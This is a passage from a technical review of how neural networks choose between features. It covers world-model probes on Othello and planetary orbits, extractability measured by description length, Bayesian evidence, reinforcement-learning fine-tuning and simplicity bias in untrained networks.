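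Pretraining also taught the networks something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to report its properties, such as which colour has more pieces, pretraining improved accuracy for all five networks on all three properties tested. The transformer's accuracy on the colour question rose from 75% to 96%.

Vafa and colleagues take these tasks as support for the probe because performance on them correlates with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). They report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 but omit the signs. Judging by their published scores, the correlation with accuracy is negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Guessing raises the ratio because it pushes D-IB towards 1. In Othello, the RNN without pretraining has a ratio of about 23, while every other network is below 5. These correlations therefore don't show that the probe predicts how well a model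 will learn new tasks.

### Planetary orbits

For the orbital test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

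The state here consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The team fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state. The adapted models often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

A second test used gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

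F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system's planets. A model with the right bias would have drawn arrows pointing at the sun, four times as long at half the distance. The model's arrows were often wrong in both direction and length. An oracle that simply averaged the two labelled points with the most similar states predicted the forces well.

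They then fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the model's predictions and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂),

and another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). Three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law every time.

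Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from one fine-tuned model, and symbolic regression returns some formula even for erratic predictions. A safer conclusion is that no short law describes the model's predictions.

The force-size task is also inherently difficult because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass. A model given only positions cannot infer that mass, while the oracle receives it as an input. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by adding two labelled points from each test orbit to the training data. The solar-system test avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces within each orbit. They also pretrained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and symbolic regression still gave a wrong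 law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

### From extrapolation to the world model

The argument that such a model lacks the world model can be set out in six steps:

1. In every synthetic task, the output depends only on the postulated state.
2. After fine-tuning on these tasks, the model's predictions for new inputs do not follow that state.
3. If the pretrained model favoured rules based on the state, fine-tuning would have produced predictions that follow it.
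4. So the pretrained model does not favour such rules.
5. A model that has learned the world model favours rules based on its state.
6. So the pretrained model has not learned the world model.

The tasks satisfy the first premise by design, and the experiments measured the second. The dispute is about the two linking premises, which are that fine-tuning would reveal a preference for the state and that having a world model implies such a preference.

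Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, challenge both. They repeated the orbital experiment but also froze the pretrained transformer and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 out-of-distribution test sets, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs. After full fine-tuning, the model's own predictions correlated at 0.05. For Jupiter the correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun repelled the planet. Internò and colleagues argue that the model had encoded the physics and that fine-tuning overwrote it.

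This would undermine the conclusion that the model never learned anything about force. It would leave the claim about inductive bias largely intact, because a model can represent a feature without preferring it, and Vafa and colleagues aimed to test how a model learns rather than what its activations contain. If fine-tuning discards the force information and produces another rule, that is evidence about which rule the model favours under that procedure.

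The procedure could still be an unfair test of the model. Internò and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, so a rule that ignored some of the physics could fit it, while the pretraining data covered a wide range. Their own probe was trained on 10,000 examples from the wider range. Their comparison therefore changes both the variety of the data and whether the weights are updated, and can't show which caused the collapse. Narrow data also can't explain the failure on force size, because Vafa and colleagues used 9,000 systems with varied stars for that test.

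Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. In a simulated supernova, which the pretrained networks predicted poorly, Internò and colleagues found that a linear probe's energy estimates were off by 140% on average, compared with 18% for a fully fine-tuned network. The fine-tuned network had probably learned the task from scratch during fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. In Othello, raising the number of examples from 10 to 500 moved the transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. A score from the inductive bias probe therefore depends on both the pretrained model and how it is adapted.

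### Kepler's model or Newton's

Even if the model doesn't favour Newton's state, it may favour a different one that also predicts orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in *From Kepler to Newton*. They first examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that its input layer represented position only roughly. Dividing coordinates into bins gives neighbouring bins unrelated starting vectors, and training had only partly corrected this. The best linear prediction of position from the trained vectors had an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

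Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on simple elliptical orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding some noise to the inputs. They varied the context length (the number of past positions the model can use) and trained linear probes for two sets of quantities.

| Context length | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
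| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Models with a long context seem to fit a Keplerian ellipse to the past positions and extend it. Models given only two positions, which are enough to determine the next one under Newton's law, compute something very close to the force. In this setting, the long-context models predicted better despite their less Newtonian representation, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

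These results weaken the case that Internò and colleagues make for Newtonian knowledge. An R² of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95, so even the models that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian had force readings with a correlation of at least 0.91. The two experiments used different data, but a correlation that high is not enough to distinguish a Newtonian model from a Keplerian one. The best formula that Internò and colleagues recovered contains an inverse-square term but also an added sine term, and two simpler candidates had no inverse-square term.

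Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their models, so it is unknown whether the two-position model would learn new tasks in a Newtonian way. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several world models can do equally well when a model has only one task, and that more varied tasks could favour Newton's. Ellipses work for a planet orbiting a star but fail for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. Orbits alone are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the red circles and blue squares, and give a learner little reason to prefer forces to ellipses.

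### Large general models

The orbital transformer was trained only on coordinates. Large language models have read about Newton's law many times, so its failure may be weak evidence about them. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa asked only whether models had so far progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

Vafa and colleagues tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet with the sun at the origin, gave the force at 10 of them, and asked for the rest without saying that the numbers were forces. In one prompt, the force at (−26.06, −7.01) was 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, so the constant in an inverse-square law would be 0.0212. At (−20.28, −15.66), where the squared distance is about 657, the force must therefore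 be 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. A model that recognised the pattern could have filled in the whole list this way, but most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from any of the three models' predictions. The test covered only five solar systems, and because it relied on in-context learning, it doesn't show what these models would have learned from fine-tuning.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test in which recalling textbook physics is less useful. It has 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as forces that change over time or come from invisible particles. Eleven language models chose experiments, saw the resulting motion, and submitted a program to predict it and a written explanation. Passing a world required both accurate predictions and a nearly complete explanation. The best models passed about half the worlds and consistently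 failed on those with hidden structure. The model with the most accurate predictions did not have the best explanations, and it gained less from extra rounds of experiments. More accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee better understanding in large general models either. However, these models were told to look for a law and could reason at length, so the test doesn't show which rule they would adopt by default in fine-tuning.

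## Extractability: how easily a feature can be detected

A model has to be fine-tuned before tests with ambiguous training data can show which feature it prefers. Lovering and colleagues wanted to predict the preference beforehand, and they started from earlier results on BERT. Other researchers had used probes to recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy, yet the fine-tuned BERT in McCoy and colleagues' experiment relied on word overlap as a shortcut. Lovering and colleagues suspected that both features were available to BERT but that word overlap was easier to detect.

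They hypothesise that a model's use of the target feature depends on two things. The first is how extractable that feature is relative to the competing one. A feature is more extractable if a classifier starting from the pretrained model needs less data and effort to detect it. The second is the counterexample rate, the share of training examples that have the competing feature without the target one. In the running example, these counterexamples are the red squares with label 0. The model should need many red squares to learn the shape rule if circles are harder to detect than redness, and few or none if they are easier.

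### Measuring extractability in bits

Lovering and colleagues measured extractability with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who can already see the inputs. They used a version of this information-theoretic measure that Voita and Titov (2020) had adapted for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Accuracy can't measure extractability, because a classifier may detect two features equally well after learning one from ten examples and the other from ten thousand.

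Suppose Alice has a list of sentences with their labels, and Bob has only the sentences. If they share a classifier that gives the correct label a probability p, Alice can send Bob that label in −log₂ p bits. This takes 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.1 bits when p is 0.93, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01, so the message gets shorter as the classifier gets better at predicting the labels.

Bob doesn't have the trained classifier, however, and sending him its weights could take far more bits than sending the labels. The prequential code (the name combines "predictive" and "sequential") avoids this problem. Alice and Bob start with identical models and agree on a training procedure, including the random seed. Alice sends the first block of labels without using the model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train on that block and get the same classifier, which Alice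 uses to encode the second block. They train again on the first two blocks, and continue until Bob has every label. If the first block has t₁ labels and there are S blocks, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels in block i + 1 | their inputs, classifier trained on blocks 1 to i),

where i runs from 1 to S − 1.

Here is the calculation for 16 two-way labels sent in blocks of 4, 4 and 8:

| Block | Easy feature | Hard feature |
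|---|---|---|
| First 4 labels | 4 × 1 = 4 bits | 4 × 1 = 4 bits |
| Next 4 labels | 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits | 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 bits |
| Last 8 labels | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 bits | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 bits |
| Total | 6.8 bits | 14.2 bits |

The description length is 6.8 bits for the easy feature and 14.2 bits for the hard one. Without any learning, both would be 16 bits. The easy feature has a short description because the classifier predicts it well after only a few labels. Lovering and colleagues define relative extractability as the description length of the competing feature divided by that of the target feature, so a ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to detect. The ratio here is 6.8/14.2, or about 0.48, if the hard feature is the target, and about 2.1 if the easy one is.

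The code works well for neural networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) used it to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length. Voita and Titov showed that it can also distinguish cases that can't be told apart by accuracy. They trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech from the word vectors of a language model called ELMo, and another to predict a tag assigned to each word at random. The probe for the random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% against 93.7%, because it could memorise them, but those tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the parts of speech.

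A description length combines the cost of learning a feature with the cost of the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Some researchers separate the two by subtracting what the labels would have cost with the final classifier. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) treats the difference, known as regret, as a measure of the learned model's complexity. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the final model's loss on held-out examples instead:

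excess description length = L − n × (final held-out loss per label),

where n is the number of training labels. They developed this quantity to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one.

The excess can rank features by difficulty in the wrong order, so it cannot replace the total for that purpose. Suppose the final classifiers in the worked example still need 0.1 bits per label for the easy feature and 0.8 for the hard one. The excess is 6.8 − 1.6 = 5.2 bits for the easy feature and 14.2 − 12.8 = 1.4 bits for the hard one. The hard feature has the smaller excess because the classifier has barely begun to learn it. In the extreme case, Donoway and colleagues show that completely random labels have an excess close to zero, although no classifier can compress them.

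### A test with number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on a small recurrent network with no pretraining. The inputs were sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the competing feature was always the presence of the number 2. They chose four target features of different difficulty and measured the description length of each, in thousands of bits:

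| Target feature | Competing feature's length | Target feature's length |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 0.42 | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 0.37 | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 0.37 | 397.64 |

The ratio was about 1.26 for the first target feature and no more than about 0.002 for the others. Each training set started as 200,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither. The team then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the examples with counterexamples.

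When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors on any kind of input once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the data (200 sequences). When it had to compare the first and last numbers, it kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training set. At every counterexample rate, the order of the four features by extractability roughly matched their order by the network's performance.

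Alice could send 200,000 binary labels in 200,000 bits without any model, yet two of the target features required more. Lovering and colleagues traced this to overfitting. Classifiers trained on the small early blocks made confident predictions that were often wrong, and a confident error takes many bits to encode. The largest description lengths therefore reflect overconfidence as well as slow learning, so the order of the features is more trustworthy than the exact ratios between their description lengths.

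### A test with pretrained language models

For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. The target features came from three areas of grammar:

- A verb has to agree with its subject, as in "the girls are playing".
- Words such as "ever" need a suitable context, so "no girl ever played" is acceptable and "a girl ever played" is not.
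- A verb can lack its usual object in "I know what you recognized" but not in "I know that you recognized".

The competing features were simpler properties such as a sentence's length, its tense, or the presence of certain words. In one pair, the target feature was subject-verb agreement, and the competing feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" removes the agreement but leaves the singular noun, which gives a counterexample.

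The team built 20 such pairs of features. For each pair, they fine-tuned every model on 2,000 sentences at the same seven counterexample rates, with three seeds. They recorded the lowest rate at which the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.99. They then calculated the rank correlation between this rate and relative extractability over the 20 pairs. A correlation of −1 would mean that the rate needed always fell as the target feature's relative extractability rose.

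Four of the models were pretrained transformers: BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. The fifth was a recurrent network that started with pretrained GloVe word vectors. The table also gives the correlations for a second measure of extractability, the area under the curve of validation loss during training.

| Model | Extractability from description length | Extractability from loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 |
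| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| GloVe network | −0.58 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 |

All four transformers show the predicted pattern under both measures. When the target feature was much easier to detect than the competing one, they learned the right rule even from fully ambiguous data. The ranking of the models means little, since BERT and T5 swap places between the two measures. The result for the GloVe network is unreliable because it could learn only 11 of the 20 target features even without a competing feature, and its correlation vanishes under the second measure.

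On a web page about the work, Lovering and colleagues report that relative extractability has a correlation of 0.79 for BERT and 0.57 for T5 with the model's average F-score. These correlations are positive because models score better when the target feature is easier to detect. They measure a different quantity from the figures in the table.

The 20 pairs are also less varied than they might seem, because many share a target feature. Nine involve missing objects, seven agreement and four words like "ever". Most of the predictive power came from the competing feature. For RoBERTa, the competing feature's description length alone gave a correlation of −0.73, almost the same as the ratio, while the target feature's length alone gave only 0.14. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models readily drop shortcuts that are hard to detect than that they readily adopt easily detected target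 features.

### How much the correlations show

Most probes, including those of Voita and Titov, leave the pretrained model's weights frozen, but Lovering and colleagues measured a feature's extractability by fine-tuning the whole model to detect it. Their measure is therefore close to how fast the model learns the feature during fine-tuning. It can't show how much of the feature's extractability was already in the representation and how much came from how easily training could change the representation.

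The experiment found that how quickly a model learns each of two features separately predicts which one it will use when both are available. This could have turned out otherwise, but it is a weaker result than predicting behaviour from the model's representation before fine-tuning.

The two measures being correlated are even more alike for the target feature. Sentences with the target feature but not the competing one were often difficult to write, so Lovering and colleagues measured the target feature's description length by training a model to separate sentences with both features from counterexamples. A model has to make the same distinction to do well in the main experiment. On the number sequences, where they could compare this method with a direct one, the two methods ranked the four target features in the same order.

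The test also lacked target-only sentences, so a model could score perfectly by calling a sentence grammatical only if it had both features. The recorded counterexample rate therefore shows when a model began to use the target feature, not when it stopped using the competing one. The networks trained on number sequences were tested on target-only inputs, and they often failed on them when the target feature was hard to detect.

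Extractability also depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues include the initial weights and the training algorithm in their definition, and the result varies with the order of the examples. Lovering and colleagues found that T5 needed more counterexamples than the other transformers. They think this may be because they gave it a new output layer instead of having it write its answers as text, as it did in pretraining. Some of the bits sent early in fine-tuning may also be needed for learning the format of the answers. Donoway and colleagues show in a simple model that these bits can come before any learning of the task itself.

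Lovering and colleagues do not claim that extractability causes a model to use a feature. A third factor, such as how often the feature mattered in pretraining, could affect both. They suggest changing a feature's extractability with an extra stage of training and then checking whether the model's preference changes too. Later work has used this kind of causal test.

### Why the cheaper feature should win

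There is a theoretical reason to expect the pattern. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a neural network as if it chose the rule that gives the shortest total description of its training labels. For N examples, a rule's expected total is

total = C + N × d,

where C is the cost in bits of describing the rule and d is the average cost of each label once the rule is known. The target rule has a higher C but a lower d than the competing rule. It becomes the cheaper of the two when

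N > (C(target) − C(competing)) / (d(competing) − d(target)).

This formula connects the two parts of the extractability hypothesis. Suppose that the target rule takes 200 more bits to describe than the competing rule and predicts every label perfectly. If 10% of the examples are counterexamples, and half of the rest have both features and half have neither, then 55% of all examples have the competing feature, and about 18% of those have label 0. A learner that uses only the competing feature then needs an average of 0.38 bits per label to encode the labels, so the target rule gives a shorter total description after about 530 examples. If only 1% are counterexamples, the competing rule needs just 0.07 bits per label, and the crossover comes at about 2,800 examples. With a training set of 2,000, the learner would therefore favour the target rule at 10% but not at 1%. With no counterexamples,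 the competing rule also predicts every label, so the learner favours whichever rule is shorter to describe, however much data there is.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The label depended on whether the digit was smaller or greater than 5, but the digit's colour and a small watermark also carried information about the label. They estimated C for each feature by training networks on data in which only that feature predicted the label and computing the regret of the prequential code. They used these estimates to calculate the dataset size at which a network should switch from one feature to another. They then trained networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded when the switch occurred. Across all variants of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

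With enough training examples, networks that had been using the shape of the digit switched to the watermarks, which predicted the training labels better but required memorising many patterns. The link between watermark and label could change in a new setting, so a smaller dataset sometimes produced a more robust classifier.

The theory predicts an all-or-nothing switch, but the networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near the switching point. Marty and colleagues also note that the theory assumes rules that rely on entirely separate features. They started their networks from random weights, so the experiment does not cover pretraining. They suggest that pretraining would lower C and bring the switch forward if the model had already learned some of the structure behind the target rule, because it would have less left to learn. This agrees with the inoculation results of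 Warstadt and colleagues, whose models needed fewer counterexamples the more text they had seen in pretraining.

The formula depends on the difference between two description lengths, whereas Lovering and colleagues mainly report their ratio. They found that the relationship held for both, so we can't tell from their data which is better.

### Probing as Bayesian evidence

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* starts from the idea that a pretrained representation is useful if it helps a model learn a task from less data. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore proposed to measure the inductive bias that a representation provides for a whole task, rather than the extractability of one feature relative to another. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, also known as the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that a model would produce the correct labels if its parameters were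 drawn at random from its prior:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ,

where D is the data and θ stands for the parameters. A model too simple to produce the labels has low evidence. So does a very flexible one, because it spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels.

Evidence and description length are closely related. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, write the log evidence as a sum over the examples:

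log P(D) = log P(D₁) + log P(D₂ | D₁) + log P(D₃ | D₁, D₂) + …

Each term, with its logarithm in base 2 and its sign reversed, is the number of bits needed to send one label after learning from the earlier ones. If Alice and Bob update their model by Bayes' rule, their prequential code is therefore exactly −log₂ P(D) bits long. If one representation let them send a set of labels in 6.8 bits and another needed 14.2, the first would have about 170 times as much evidence. Gradient descent isn't exact Bayesian updating, so the relation is only approximate for ordinary networks. Lyle and colleagues proved a version of it for linear models and infinitely wide networks.

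For each fixed representation, Immer and colleagues searched for the probe with the highest evidence among linear probes and small neural networks with different weight penalties. This prevents a poorly chosen probe from making a good representation look bad. On 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones, whereas earlier studies that compared accuracy sometimes found that random representations did better.

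Multilingual BERT was better than fastText, an older set of word vectors, at identifying grammatical case in every language tested except Turkish. FastText was better at identifying tense, and at all the word-level tasks in Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to fastText building each word's vector from fragments of the word, which suits a language that adds many endings to its words. A representation's inductive bias can therefore be good for one task and poor for another, even within the same language.

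Immer and colleagues point out that their measure covers everything a representation offers and doesn't require specifying which features are spurious. This is an advantage when the competing features are unknown, but it also means the evidence can't be used to predict which rule a model will learn from ambiguous data. A representation would have high evidence on a training set of red circles and blue squares whether it made colour or shape easy to detect. To predict how the model will label a red square, a researcher still has to compare the two features.

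Even without a change of distribution, high evidence doesn't guarantee good predictions. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue that evidence measures how well the prior predicts the training data, while users want to know how well the trained model will predict new data. For example, a model might begin with confident wrong guesses and then learn fast. If it needs 3 bits for each of the first four labels, 0.2 for each of the next four and 0.05 for each of the last eight, the total is 13.2 bits, nearly twice the 6.8 bits of the easy feature in the worked example, even though this model's final predictions are better. Lotfi and colleagues found that evidence and generalisation could even be negatively correlated across network architectures. Their partial remedy is to condition on some of the data first and score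 only the predictions for the rest, which removes the penalty for early wrong guesses.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that high evidence does mathematically guarantee good performance on new data, provided that the Bayesian inference is done correctly. Lotfi and colleagues accept this connection but deny that it makes evidence a good way to choose between trained models. Their argument is also a reason not to rely on the total number of bits alone when measuring extractability. The same total can come from slow learning or from a bad start followed by fast learning, and these may have different effects on which feature a model ends up using.

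### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model the correct answers. Developers of language models also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tests whether extractability also matters in reinforcement learning.

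They had GPT-2 continue the openings of film reviews, and a second model scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the opening had the target feature, and for negative text if it didn't. As before, a competing feature accompanied the target feature in training. In one task, the target feature was a rating of at least six out of ten, and the competing feature was the word "review" after the rating.

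The main experiment used six pairs of features, with relative extractability from 0.19 to 5.64. When the training data contained no counterexamples, GPT-2 earned more reward on the disambiguating prompts if the target feature was relatively easy to detect. The number of counterexamples it needed also followed the predicted order:

| Target feature | Competing feature | Relative extractability | Counterexample rate needed |
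|---|---|---|---|
| An even number of spaces | An opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| A rating of six or more | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The opening word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |

GPT-2 needed no counterexamples when the target feature was easiest to detect. Similar patterns appeared with a larger version of GPT-2, with a reward based on toxicity instead of sentiment, and with a small transformer trained on sequences of digits.

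The first row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-2 may have given up on both features instead of switching to the target one. "Rate needed" is the counterexample rate at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on prompts with only the competing feature, which call for negative text. At a rate of 50%, three-quarters of all training prompts call for negative text. GPT-2's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at that rate, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

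Adding counterexamples clearly improved results on target-only prompts only in the ratings task. In the other tasks, GPT-2 may have learned to write positive text only when both features were present, which is the rule that the grammar experiments could not detect. Even if a model stops relying on a shortcut where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it may not act on the target feature alone.

Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, reasoning that developers would discard such a model. The correlations therefore apply only to runs that earned a high reward on those prompts. The models were also very small by current standards, and each task had a single competing feature, while a reward used to train a deployed model could fit many features at once.

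## Why some features are easier to use than others

Extractability measures how easily a model detects a feature, but it doesn't explain why some features are easier to detect. Part of the difference exists before training, because a network's design makes some functions far more likely than others. Pretraining then changes which features are easy to detect, depending on what appears in the data and how often.

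### Simplicity bias in untrained networks

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to fit data with simple functions. Researchers define "simple" in several ways, including two common ones: the function has a short description, or its output changes slowly as its input changes.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this bias in networks with random weights. Their main network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave one output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. The counts followed a curve that gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 90. If all functions were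 equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared more than once.

The common functions were also simple, as measured by how well a standard compression method shortened their output strings. For example, a function that copies its first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses well. This fits a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce function f, K(f) is its approximate complexity in bits, and a and b are constants for the network. If a is 1, then 20 extra bits of complexity lower the bound by a factor of about a million. The bound does not prove that a network is biased. It implies only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple.

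In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias explains good generalisation by varying its strength. They used networks with an S-shaped activation function called tanh, in which larger initial weights weaken the bias. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

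Even the weakly biased networks favoured simple functions, the simplest of which were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, since the number of functions roughly doubles with each bit of complexity. For example, there are about 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions as 20-bit ones. If each 100-bit function is 2^80 times less likely than each 20-bit one, the network produces the two kinds equally often. If each is only 2^40 times less likely, the network produces 100-bit functions about a trillion times as often as 20-bit ones. In the strongly biased networks, the lower probability of each complex function nearly cancelled out the larger number of them.

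Simplicity bias is not a property of all neural networks, however. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured the complexity of random networks by compressibility and in two other ways, based on the polynomials or the waves that add up to the function. The wave measure is an average frequency,

C(f) = Σₖ k × f̃(k) / Σₖ f̃(k),

where f̃(k) is the size of the component with frequency k. A function made only of waves of frequency 2 scores 2, and one split evenly between frequencies 2 and 20 scores 11. Networks with the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, nearly always had low scores. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard range, also lowered complexity. Tanh and sine activations raised it when the weights were large. Transformers contain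 components that push in both directions, but an untrained GPT-2 still generated fairly compressible text.

These differences affected which feature a trained network used. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits, so that both the colour and the digit predicted the label. Networks that favoured low complexity relied on the colour, while those that favoured intermediate complexity were the most accurate on the digit. In a modular arithmetic task with three versions, ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly but generalised only on the version with the lowest frequency. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned the scale of their activations.

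Results from random weights apply only indirectly to fine-tuning, which starts from one particular setting of the weights. They also describe whole functions, but predicting which feature a model will use requires comparing individual features.

### Reading the preference from an untrained network

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared how easily linear probes could read the shape, colour and texture of objects from the activations of two image networks before and after training. Before training, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on labels that two of these features each predicted perfectly. Afterwards, probes could read colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. The less readable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to read than before training, even though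 it predicted every label.

The order of the features in the untrained network therefore predicted which one would dominate. The test covered only two pairs of features, and it measured what the networks represented rather than which feature determined their answers. Scimeca and colleagues provide behavioural evidence for the same order, since their networks based their answers on colour when shape was equally predictive.

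In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen directly tested which features a network uses. Each input was a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was a linear function of half the bits, while the hard one required an exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. Probes could reliably read the hard feature only in networks that used it.

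### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a model might rely on a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training label. Availability covers everything that makes a model more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify. It is close to extractability, but Hermann and colleagues set it when they construct the data instead of measuring it in a model. They define a model's shortcut bias as

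bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best possible classifier,

where reliance is how much more closely a classifier's answers follow the competing feature than the target feature. Subtracting the second term matters because even a perfect statistician would give some weight to a competing feature that carries information.

One set of experiments varied a feature's availability, or how easy it is to use, mainly through amplification, the size of the numbers that encode the feature. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more amplified one, and with enough amplification they relied more on a less predictive feature. This bias towards amplified features was stronger in deeper networks. In images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, a network relied more on the colour of the larger object, even when that colour was less predictive.

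Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for how a feature's predictivity and amplification combine in wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average value in one class and the boundary between the classes. Predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than 1.24 times the other's. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and the derivation assumes that the data have little spread.

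Linear networks showed almost no such bias, unlike the two-weight model described earlier, which followed colour because larger numbers encoded it. The difference comes from the training data. Shape and colour never disagreed in the two-weight example, so many pairs of weights fitted equally well. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the features often disagreed, which determines the best linear rule. A linear model can cancel any amplification by shrinking the corresponding weight.

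Availability also affected what networks learned from photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds against backgrounds that partly predicted the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, made them more accurate on birds whose background predicted the wrong type. Networks pretrained on the large ImageNet dataset behaved similarly.

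### Strong and weak representations of learned features

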